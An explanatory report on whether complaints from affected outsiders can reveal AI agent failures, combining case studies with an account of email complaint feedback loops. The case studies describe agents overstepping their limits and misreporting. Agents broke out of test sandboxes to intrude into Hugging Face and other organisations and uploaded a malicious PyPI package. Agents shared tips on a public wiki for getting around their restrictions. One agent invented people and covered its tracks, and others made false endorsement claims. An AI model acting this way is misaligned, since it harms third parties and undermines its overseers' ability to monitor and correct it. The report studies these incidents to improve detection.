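# Reports from affected parties as a source of data on AI agent failures

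## What a deployer can and cannot see of its agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or networks with little step-by-step human direction. Agents send email, fill in forms, buy goods, edit web pages and write software, so their mistakes often affect people who never chose to use the agent and have no relationship with whoever runs it. Some of those people complain. Email providers and banks have long collected similar complaints about spam and fraud and looked for patterns in the totals. Whether the same practice could reveal failures of AI agents depends first on how much the company running an agent can already see.

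### One agent, 500 emails

Suppose a small software company tells an agent to find new customers. The agent searches the web, draws up a list of 500 strangers, writes to each of them and records 500 successful sends in its log.

The company is the deployer, the person or organisation that runs the agent. The developer is the organisation that trained the agent's model. One organisation can be both, but this company rents its model from someone else. Each of the 500 strangers is a receiving party, meaning anyone outside the deployer whom an agent's action reaches. A website, a shop, a bank or a software project can also be a receiving party. A stranger who marks the message as spam or writes back to object makes a report, which is a statement by or for a receiving party that a particular automated action was unwanted, harmful or suspicious. Attribution means linking the message to the agent,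 deployer or developer behind it.

"Successful" in that log means only that the receiving mail server accepted the message and returned the code 250. Wormly's *250 OK Response*, a help page for people who run mail servers, warns that a spam filter may still keep the message from its reader. The log would contain the same 500 entries whether the recipients were all pleased or all angry, or the messages all went to junk folders.

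### Four partial views

The deployer has the fullest record of its agent's actions. It can keep the instruction it gave, every tool call and every reply code. It can also see responses such as bounced messages and angry replies if someone reads the inbox, but it cannot directly observe what happens outside its own systems.

The developer sees the text going into its model and the text coming out. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer logs each call with its input, output, time, session and account, but cannot observe the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world. In practice, a developer may see even less. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface. They could not reliably group requests into sessions or tell whether the financial trades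 the model ordered took place. A developer in that position could see 500 requests to send an email without knowing whether they formed one campaign or were a test.

Sometimes a platform sits between the two. AWS's *Data retention*, part of the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, describes a setting under which Amazon neither stores requests and responses durably nor passes them to the model's developer. For certain models, Amazon instead requires customers to permit sharing. Whether the developer can see the 500 emails can therefore depend on one setting. The email service is also an intermediary, and it can see addresses, volume and timing, but not the instruction that started the campaign.

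Only the recipient knows whether the message was welcome, but the recipient sees just one of the 500 messages and has little idea where it came from. Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability gap: the people dealing with the agent cannot see the model calls behind it, the developer cannot see the interactions that prompted those calls, and neither can link the agent to an account alone. The gap persists even when the victim is technically sophisticated, as the AI hosting company Hugging Face was when an OpenAI agent intruded into its systems in 2026. An agent's account of itself does not necessarily help. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) printed a message whose sender claimed to be an autonomous Claude instance under orders not to borrow its operator's identity. A recipient cannot verify a statement like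 that or learn from it whom to complain to.

The person who needs a remedy for an agent's action is often not the person who gave the agent permission. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it reviewed, but those third parties rarely got notice, an identifier for the action or a way to challenge it.

### Failures that leave a normal-looking log

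A deployer can see many of its agent's failures, such as tool errors, bounced messages and overspending, but it usually can't see when contact was unwanted. In December 2025 the organisation AI Digest told ten agents to perform random acts of kindness as part of AI Village, its long-running public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a timeline summarised by a language model, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators. They checked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the message in the Sent folder. The goal also required confirmation that recipients appreciated the gesture, and the agents treated the general silence as a good sign. On the fourth day they found complaints from two well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, and the organisers then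 banned unsolicited email.

Another outsider, the programmer Simon Willison, traced a message that had annoyed the software engineer Rob Pike to the AI Village. He could look up what the agents had been doing because AI Digest publishes replays of their activity. He could not have done so if the deployer had kept its logs private.

Recipients will not catch every false statement that a deployer misses, and some are easier for the deployer to spot. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky reviewed about 300 emails that four Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send to charities and game journalists over two weeks. Most contained errors or inventions. For example, the charity Heifer International turned down a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built, but the agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated it and was deploying it around the world. A list of sent emails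 would not have revealed the problem, but one agent's memory file contained both the rejection and the supposed endorsement, and Tekofsky found the contradiction by reading. A charity that received the email would have had to ask Heifer whether the claim was true. Few charities received it, because the agents had invented most of the addresses and only a few dozen messages reached a person.

Harm may also emerge long after the log entry. A customer might sign up because of a false endorsement and learn the truth three months later. If developers keep their logs for a limited time, as Chocron and colleagues assume, there may be no record left to match the customer's report.

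The receiving party can be another agent, and nobody may be watching either one closely. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, describes agents passing libellous claims to one another. The sending agent's log would show a delivered message, and the damage would appear, if anywhere, in what the receiving agent did next.

Some harms are too small for anyone to bother reporting. If each of the 500 strangers loses half a minute to the sales email, they lose a little over four hours in total, but no single recipient has lost enough to complain. If the same agent runs every day, the total grows while each person's reason to complain hardly changes.

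### How strong is the case that deployers miss things?

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that many cloud companies and deployers already monitor their AI systems, but that harm may occur outside those systems. In their example, a deployer's agent A passes infectious code or prompts to agent B, and the deployer would not observe what then happens to B. Information about such events has to come from whoever witnesses them, which for Chan and colleagues includes other agents as well as people. The argument is strongest for agents that people run on their own computers, because no intermediary can monitor them and their counterparties may be the only witnesses.

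Chan and colleagues are right to say only that downstream effects "could be invisible", because how much a deployer can see varies. Complaints about the AI Village reached the agents' own inbox, so the deployer could learn of the failure within days. A deployer could also read transcripts, as Tekofsky did, or ask a sample of recipients what they thought. It misses the effects entirely only if it receives no feedback or nobody checks. How often that happens is an empirical question.

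Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that developers and deployers may be unable to detect an incident when its effects are diffuse, and that detection then relies entirely on reports from the people affected. As evidence that automated monitoring has gaps, they cite a finding that humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

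*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of thousands of incident records from Microsoft's internal database, covering June 2020 to February 2024. The incidents involved generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI, and all had been mitigated or resolved. Humans reported 38.3% of them and automated monitors reported the rest. In a comparison set from Microsoft's other cloud services, humans reported 13.7%. Part of the difference is explained by the immaturity of the generative AI services, since 45.9% were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Human reports were also more reliable, with 6.6% being false alarms compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts.

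This is decent evidence that a capable company can overlook faults in its own product until a person points them out. For agents that harm strangers it is only indirect:

- "Humans" covers Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers. Customers have an account and a support desk, and the recipient of an unwanted email has neither.
- The incidents are faults in a service. Among the severe ones that the researchers read closely, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% invalid model output.
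- The percentage is a share of incidents that somebody noticed. An incident that escaped both monitors and people never entered the database, so the figure cannot show how much Microsoft missed.

### Other kinds of report

Existing channels would mostly miss the 500 emails. User feedback comes from the person who gave the instruction, whose log is full of successes. Security flaw disclosure, including the bug bounties that some AI companies pay researchers for their findings, covers weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but no attacker was involved in this case.

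Public incident databases draw heavily on news coverage, which leaves out events as minor as a dull sales email, although some databases also accept submissions from anyone. They contain little information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. They also don't measure how often agents fail, a limit that *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) acknowledges for its own 336 records.

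The law requires some companies to report incidents, but only grave ones, according to thresholds set out by Sidhu and colleagues. The EU AI Act's "serious incidents" include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, with reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days. California's SB 53 generally gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", a category centred on death, injury and catastrophic risk. Unwanted email falls far below both thresholds. The duty to report also falls on the company, which cannot report even a serious incident if it does not know about it.

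### What an email reveals about its sender

The recipient of an email can at least try to trace it, because each message comes from a machine with a network address and carries a sender's address that ends in a domain name, such as example.com. By default, any machine can use any domain. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, described a check in which the owner of a domain publishes a list of the machines that may send in its name, and the receiving server checks the connecting machine against the list. Kitterman expected a domain's reputation to be a better guide than a network address's, because domains stay the same for longer. The other common check is set out in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, a standard from the IETF, the body that maintains the internet's technical rules. The sending side adds a cryptographic signature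 to the message, and the receiver verifies it with a public key fetched from the signing domain. A valid signature shows that the domain's owner claims some responsibility for the message and that the signed content has not changed on the way. *Email Authentication*, a summary from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights messaging abuse, states that authentication does not establish who wrote a message or whether it is legitimate. A recipient can trace a message to the company if the agent sends it from the company's own domain, but if the agent uses a free webmail account, the verified domain belongs to the webmail provider. In both cases, SPF and DKIM cannot show that an agent wrote the message, or which model it ran on.

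### Six conditions

For reports from receiving parties to reveal failures that deployers miss, six things have to hold.

1. The failure is visible to the receiver. A stranger recognises an unwanted email at once, but may have no means of recognising a false claim about somebody else's charity.
2. The action is attributable. Someone has to be able to link it to an agent, a deployer or a developer, even if the recipient cannot do so alone.
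3. Receiving parties report it. Half a minute of annoyance may not justify a minute spent on a form.
4. The totals support an inference. A collector, the body that receives reports and adds them up, needs a denominator, the total number of actions against which to count the reported failures. Twelve complaints about 500 emails and twelve about 500,000 are very different findings.
5. Somebody acts on the result. The deployer, the developer or a platform has to investigate and change something.
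6. Reporting does not cost too much privacy or invite too much misuse. A forwarded complaint can expose the recipient's address and correspondence, and a competitor can file complaints about emails that bothered nobody.

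## Case reports: who noticed when an agent harmed an outsider

After an agent harms an outsider, it can take time for somebody to notice the harm and to work out whose agent caused it. In the cases that have come to light since late 2025, affected parties often noticed the harm quickly, though some did not notice it at all, and they rarely identified the deployer without help.

### An email and a blog post

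The simplest case is the thank-you email that Rob Pike received from the AI Village in December 2025. Pike could tell the message was unwanted as soon as he read it, and he complained publicly on Christmas Day. Simon Willison published a reconstruction of the incident the next day.

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, turned down code that an agent had submitted, and the agent published a post attacking him. Shambaugh noticed the harm himself and described the episode on his own blog. It was harder for him to identify the person responsible, because he could see the agent's account name but not who ran it. The operator eventually got in touch, but anonymously.

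### The German wiki

DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in a decade when AI agents began filling it with messages in May 2026. OpenAI was running the agents on timed web research tasks, and they used the wiki to share answers and tips for getting around their restrictions. According to Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the agents first posted there on 24 May, and a human moderator first cleaned up the wiki on 2 June.

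The moderator therefore noticed within nine days. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. On the worst days, the moderator removed about 100 pages while the agents created about 400. The work took tens of hours in total, which is a lot to impose on someone looking after a nearly dormant website.

The moderator reasonably took the posts for spam. Neither Willison nor Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, mentions a complaint from the moderator to OpenAI. Some clues did point to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) lists more than 3,700 account names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and traces about 98.5% of the edits to Microsoft's Azure cloud. But anyone can choose such a name, and many companies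 rent machines from Azure.

Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, apart from a final burst of edits in early July. The Nightingale Collective, the independent researchers who reconstructed the episode, inferred that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI learned of the problem 19 days after the moderator first saw it. It is unclear what led its staff to the site, so the case does not clearly show that either the moderator's work or OpenAI's monitoring was effective.

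The connection became public on 4 September, 94 days after the first clean-up, when Nightingale published its findings. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their makers' intentions) as a research question to write up in publications.

Nightingale's researchers began their search after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, not in response to a complaint. They looked for other traces of agents on the web and asked a language model which kinds of site agents could most easily write to. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1668*, collects two news stories and OpenAI's response and links to the researchers' investigation, but it contains no report from the moderator, who noticed first.

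### Hugging Face and OpenAI

An agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure on Saturday 11 July 2026 and stayed active there until Monday 13 July. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection took five days at most. The company found the intruder through a combination of security signals, which its monitoring sorts with a language model. Staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

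The company worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it or who ran it. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published what it knew.

The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI gave its own chronology in a technical report in August:

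- On 17 July, having learned of the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. The deployer was now in touch with the victim of its own agents, and apparently neither side knew it.
- On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. Nothing about the alert pointed to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also come across the same outside account and the hostname, or network name, of an OpenAI service.
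- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives much the same account, based on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI asked for help revoking the credentials, learned that somebody had already revoked them because of the attack, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

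The hostname is the most useful detail for judging what a report could have achieved, because Hugging Face had it and OpenAI could have recognised it at once. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it, but if it was by 16 July, a direct way to pass on such clues might have saved up to four days. That would have been too late to prevent the intrusion, but it could still have helped, because OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own infrastructure as late as 19 July.

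Reuters had published a less flattering version in July, which appears in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after Hugging Face had contained it and somebody had alerted the FBI. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI recognised its responsibility only after Hugging Face's post. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them.

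OpenAI's later chronology gives the main events in the same order as Reuters, but it remains unclear whether Hugging Face's post prompted OpenAI to investigate. Reuters could not establish why staff examined the logs on the weekend of 18–19 July, whereas OpenAI attributes its investigation to the automated alert. The security blogger Pierluigi Paganini (2026) wrote that OpenAI's staff were reading Hugging Face's blog to learn what their own model had done, a claim that goes further than the evidence Reuters had.

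Even by OpenAI's own account, its monitoring did not detect the harm to Hugging Face. The 19 July alert was triggered by the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and those attacks played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, that alert would not have gone off.

OpenAI already had several internal warnings, so more information from outside might not have helped either. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, tightened its controls and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet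 a day later. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What Anthropic found in its logs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

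On 27 July Anthropic notified the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion. In the most serious incident, Claude extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data.

One of the three incidents did trigger security systems outside Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

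The removal does not seem to have alerted Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test, knew about the open internet connection until the July review, and Anthropic then informed PyPI. The agent had registered its PyPI account with a free email address, so any notice PyPI sent to the account holder would have gone to the agent. PyPI had correctly and very quickly identified a harmful action, but the only result was that the package was deleted.

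In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, when it found test runs that its first review had missed. They contained a fourth intrusion, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It narrowed these to 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

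### Outsiders who noticed but were not the source

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a case in its own tests within days. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations, all between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert that data was leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and they stopped the runs within an hour.

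In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to argue for it. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public grew suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so at least one outsider had objected while the agent was still running. AISI mentions no report from any of these people, who were dealing with false identities and had no reason to connect them to a government laboratory in London.

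Another warning came from a business partner, Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models in one of Irregular's tests. Anthropic had alerted Irregular to the Claude cases two days earlier. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

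OpenAI meanwhile started a broad review of its agents' past activity. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The activity ranged from bypassing access controls to what OpenAI calls "agent spam", which *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes as agents posting information to other people's sites in ways that may alter the sites and require cleanup. OpenAI prioritised organisations whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services they had disrupted or otherwise harmed. If OpenAI asked each organisation whether it had already noticed the activity, the answers would be better evidence about the value of victims' reports than any single case here.

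Outside researchers found further traces of agent activity that neither side had publicised. Fortune (2026) reported that Nightingale had identified a dozen more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without authorisation. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) covers a parallel investigation by the research lab Transluce, which found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a US Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no evidence of impact. The target of an attack that changes nothing has little to notice, although a developer may learn a good deal about its model from the attempt.

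### The cases side by side

| Case | Who noticed the harm first | Who identified the agent or deployer | Time taken | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village email, December 2025 | Rob Pike, the recipient | Simon Willison | About a day after Pike's complaint | Public complaint and public activity replays |
| Attack on a matplotlib maintainer, February 2026 | Scott Shambaugh, the target | The operator came forward without giving a name | Harm apparent once the post was public; operator still anonymous | Public blog posts, then private contact |
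| DSEWiki, from May 2026 | A volunteer moderator | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed | 9 days to notice, then 94 days until publication | Wiki edit history and press coverage |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | At most 5 days to notice; 9 days from the start of the intrusion to the link | Direct contact about stolen credentials |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April 2026 | Anthropic, except that PyPI removed the malicious package | Anthropic | Roughly three to four months for the earliest | Search of test transcripts |
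| Anthropic's fourth incident, January 2026 | Anthropic, as far as is known | Anthropic | Roughly seven months | Transcripts gathered for an outside evaluator |
| AISI, July 2026 | AISI raised the alarm; outsiders had objected to the code | AISI | Up to 3 days | Network security alert |

### Does log review make victims' reports unnecessary?

Anthropic's review seriously challenges the idea of relying on reports from affected parties. Two organisations had an intruder in their systems without knowing it, so no reporting form would have produced a report from them. A search of the logs found the intrusions in two days. One could reasonably conclude that the money and effort should go into better monitoring.

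For quiet intrusions I think that conclusion is mostly right.

The models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and an organisation with poor passwords is unlikely to have good intrusion detection. Victims' reports would therefore undercount harm to the easiest targets.

The evidence that victims fail to notice harm is nonetheless thin, because it comes from only the two organisations that Anthropic reached. A victim also helped bring about the log reviews. Anthropic began searching because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI knew whom its agents had attacked because its evidence matched Hugging Face's. OpenAI might have made the connection anyway from the credentials it found, but Hugging Face's findings made it much easier.

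Log review also has weaknesses, since it finds only what somebody thinks to search for, as the overlooked January incident illustrates. A model's written reasoning can also mislead reviewers. Anthropic later tested a new set of monitors that read this reasoning after the fact, and they missed the PyPI incident because Claude's insistence that it was in a simulation led them to classify the incident as harmless. PyPI's systems removed the package without seeing that reasoning. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably, so the flaw does not affect every kind of monitoring.

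The larger problem is that the result may not fully carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic was both developer and deployer in these tests, and it had complete transcripts that it could search. A small company running a sales agent may keep poor logs and have nobody to read them, so log review could work much less well there. Unwanted contact like the email to Pike would also be hard to catch this way, because it can leave a normal-looking log.

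The kind of harm seems to determine who notices first. People notice when an agent fills their website with junk or insults them in public, but they are much less likely to notice when it copies a few hundred rows from a database.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Victims noticed first in about half of the table's cases, but the share among all cases could be different, because the table includes a case only if somebody detected it, connected it to an agent and made it public. It omits harms that both the victim and the deployer missed, and harms that a victim noticed but blamed on an ordinary spammer or hacker. Transluce found activity on government websites that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI, and a less persistent investigator might never have connected any of it to AI agents.

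Most of the disclosures came in the ten weeks after 21 July 2026, but the incidents go back to January. The cluster reflects a burst of searching and is weak evidence that agents were misbehaving more often. Companies also decide which incidents are worth disclosing, and OpenAI initially left the wiki out.

Two of the investigations reported their total number of runs, and the rates differ widely. Anthropic's first review found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, which is roughly 1,900 times as often. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, some of its tasks looked impossible to solve within the rules when they weren't, and it counted attempts as well as successful intrusions. Neither rate applies to agents in everyday use, which run with different instructions and more safeguards.

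Even the numerator of a failure rate depends on what is counted. The wiki case could count as one incident, more than 15,000 edits, or several weeks of a moderator's evenings. Estimating how many incidents remain undiscovered would require sources that detect them independently of one another, but in these cases one discovery repeatedly prompted the search that led to the next.

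## Email complaint feedback loops in operation

When people complain about unwanted email, the company that runs their mailbox can count the complaints, compare them with the sender's total volume and pass them back to the sender. Email operators call this a complaint feedback loop. The company can do this because it also handles the sender's messages to many other people. By contrast, the moderator who spent six weeks deleting agents' messages from a German wiki had no obvious place to send a complaint, and could not tell how many other sites had the same trouble.

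AOL set up the first complaint feedback loop. Such loops had existed for more than a decade when *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations* (Falk, 2011) described the industry's practice. At first only internet and mailbox companies received the reports, which they used to find hacked machines and fraudulent accounts on their own networks. Companies that send newsletters and receipts in bulk joined later. The original use is closer to the problem with AI agents, because a company learned from outsiders about activity on its network that it had not noticed.

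### The path of one complaint

Suppose one of the 500 strangers in the sales campaign reads her mail at Yahoo and is annoyed.

1. She presses the "report spam" button. Yahoo already has the message and its header, the technical lines that record where it came from, so she has nothing to fill in. Falk doubts that a loop can work well without such a button. When providers ask people to forward unwanted mail to a central address instead, few manage to do it properly.
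2. Yahoo identifies the sender. Older loops mostly relied on the network address of the machine that handed over the message. According to Yahoo's *FAQs*, the company now goes by the domain in the message's DKIM signature.
3. Yahoo looks for that domain among those enrolled in its loop. If the domain is missing, no report goes out.
4. Yahoo's software builds a report around a copy of the message and emails it to the address that the sender registered. In Falk's account, providers forward every complaint without human review and do not vouch for any of them.
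5. The software company takes the woman off its list. If similar reports keep arriving, someone should also look at what the agent is writing and to whom.

Many companies send their email through a platform called an email service provider. The provider then usually receives the complaint report, works out which customer sent the message, and decides whether to warn or suspend that customer.

The woman will probably never learn what happened. Falk notes that providers and senders mostly don't tell each other what they did about a complaint, and that they rarely contact the person who made it.

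### What a report contains

*An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* (Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy, 2010) defined the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF), which nearly all feedback loops had adopted by 2011. Each ARF report has three parts. The example below is invented and leaves out the lines that separate the parts.

```
PART 1: explanation for a human reader
This is an abuse report for an email received from
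192.0.2.25 on Tue, 3 Nov 2026 09:14:00 +0000.
```

PART 2: fields for software
Feedback-Type: abuse
User-Agent: ExampleReporter/2.1
Version: 1
Original-Mail-From: <outreach@softwareco.example>
Arrival-Date: Tue, 3 Nov 2026 09:14:00 +0000
Source-IP: 192.0.2.25

PART 3: the original message
From: Sales <outreach@softwareco.example>
To: [removed]
Subject: A quick idea for your team
Message-ID: <12-3-417@softwareco.example>

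I came across your website and thought our product...
```

Only the first three fields of the second part are compulsory: the type of report, the program that produced it and the version of the format. The third part must contain the original message or at least its header. Shafranovich and colleagues tell recipients to rely on this part as evidence before anything else in the report.

Providers often remove the complainer's address for privacy, which leaves the sender unsure whom to stop mailing. Falk therefore recommends putting a code in every outgoing message. In one example code, 12 identifies the customer, 3 the campaign and 417 the recipient, so the sender can find the person in its own database. The codes also show which customers prompt the most reports. At an email platform, a handful of customers often account for the vast majority, and Falk remarks that staff soon memorize those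 customers' numbers.

An ARF report contains no reason for the complaint. The format has separate types for fraud and viruses, but Falk and Kucherawy (2012), in *Creation and Use of Email Feedback Reports*, warned that mailbox providers might use only "abuse" and that recipients might treat every type alike. A charity that spotted the AI Village agents' false claim about Heifer International would press the same button as someone uninterested in a sales pitch. The deployer would have to read the attached message and guess what was wrong with it.

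### Who may receive reports

A report can expose the person who complained, so the provider has to be sure it is sending reports to the right company. Spammers have a motive to sign up for other networks' reports, because they could harvest working email addresses from them.

Falk recommends that enrolment begin with a form and a confirmation email, preferably sent to an address such as abuse@ or postmaster@ at the applicant's domain, which an outsider should not be able to read. The provider then checks public registration records to see whether the applicant controls the network addresses it listed. The applicant accepts terms of use, and the provider can refuse or withdraw access at any time. It can refuse a sender, for example, for opening fake mailboxes and using them to report its own messages as wrongly filtered. Yahoo asks senders to verify their domain and enter a code sent to the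 reporting address. When Yahoo moved to a new system in 2024, companies that did not enrol again by 1 August stopped receiving reports.

Falk and Kucherawy call reports under such an agreement solicited, and say they are by far the most common kind. An unsolicited report goes to a company that didn't ask for it, and needs more care because the recipient may not understand the format or have anyone to deal with it. Falk and Kucherawy say the report should go to a published abuse contact at an organisation that is responsible for the message and able to act on it. A user's complaint is enough to justify a report, but a spam filter's guess is not. The recipient must also have a way to stop the reports, although there was no standard way to ask for this in 2012.

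They advise against sending the report to the abusive party itself, since doing so is likely to achieve nothing and may reveal who complained. A valid DKIM signature does not identify a safe recipient, because the signing domain may belong to the abusive party.

The practice of sending unsolicited reports was still in dispute when Falk wrote, and the industry group behind the recommendations neither endorsed nor condemned it. The argument for sending them is that some operators do not realise they have an abuse problem until complaints arrive. The argument against is that an operator may cut off any customer who receives a certain number of complaints, so a sudden new supply of reports could cut off customers who had caused no trouble before. Reports about agents would mostly be unsolicited at first, because few deployers have registered anywhere to receive them. The argument for sending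 unsolicited reports therefore seems stronger for agents, provided that nobody attaches automatic penalties to the reports.

*Complaint Feedback Loop Address Header* (Benecke, 2023) proposed a way for senders to receive complaint reports without registering with mailbox providers. The sender puts its complaint address in the header of every message, and any mailbox provider can send reports there. The provider must first check that a valid DKIM signature covers the address and matches the sender's domain. If the complaint address belongs to another company, such as an email platform, that company normally has to sign as well, to show that both agree on who gets the reports. To protect the person complaining, the provider can leave out nearly everything except the message's identifying code.

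This would help small mailbox providers, which cannot easily run their own enrolment scheme. The proposal is an experiment, not an approved internet standard. Benecke defined success as one leading mailbox provider and two senders using the header within two years, by September 2025. Yahoo and Google still direct senders to their own registration systems.

### Gmail's totals

Google doesn't send individual reports through Gmail's loop. As Google's *Feedback Loop* explains, the sender adds a header called Feedback-ID with up to four labels of its own choosing, and Google calculates a spam percentage for each label. The software company might use these:

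```
Feedback-ID: spring-offer:customer12:agent-written:softwareco
```

The last label is required and identifies the sender. The other three can stand for a campaign, a customer, a type of mail or anything else the sender wants to compare. Google tells senders not to give each message a unique label, because the percentages would then describe individual recipients. It publishes a figure only if the spam rate is unusual and the label appears in enough mail and in enough complaints from different users on the same day. The sender must also sign its mail with a domain it has verified with Google, so that nobody else can use its labels.

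Labels are most useful to companies that send for many clients. Twilio's *The How and the Why of Leveraging Gmail Feedback Loop Identifiers* gives the example of a brand that managed several senders and saw its complaint rate jump on 10 and 11 March. Twilio sorted the labels by spam rate and found which senders were responsible. According to AWS, Amazon's email service lets customers choose two of the labels and puts its own name where the sender's would go.

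With a report from Yahoo, the company can read the offending message and stop emailing the person who complained. With a percentage from Gmail, it can compare campaigns fairly but cannot tell which messages drew complaints. This is a serious limitation when an agent writes a different email to each recipient, because a campaign may contain 480 harmless emails and 20 awful ones.

### Calculating a complaint rate

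If 50,000 messages reach Gmail inboxes and 60 recipients mark them as spam, the complaint rate is 0.12%. That is slightly too high. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, senders should keep the rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%.

Google calculates each sender's complaint rate daily. Delivery gradually suffers as the rate rises above 0.1%, and the effect is worse from 0.3%. Bulk senders above 0.3% also lose access to mitigation, Google's term for help with delivery problems, until they have stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Google permanently classes anyone who sends about 5,000 messages in 24 hours to personal Gmail accounts as a bulk sender. It began enforcing its requirements more strictly in November 2025, and messages that fail them can now be rejected. But Google lists rejection as a penalty only for technical faults such as missing authentication. The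 penalties for a high complaint rate are the loss of mitigation and more mail going to spam folders.

Yahoo's limit is also 0.3%, according to *Yahoo bulk sender requirements* by Palisade, which checked Yahoo's rules on 28 July 2026. Palisade describes the limit as guidance for bulk senders, whereas Resend's *Deliverability guides* apply it to all senders. Yahoo evaluates mail continuously and may defer messages from domains with high complaint rates, so the sending server has to try again later. Yahoo won't say how many messages make someone a bulk sender.

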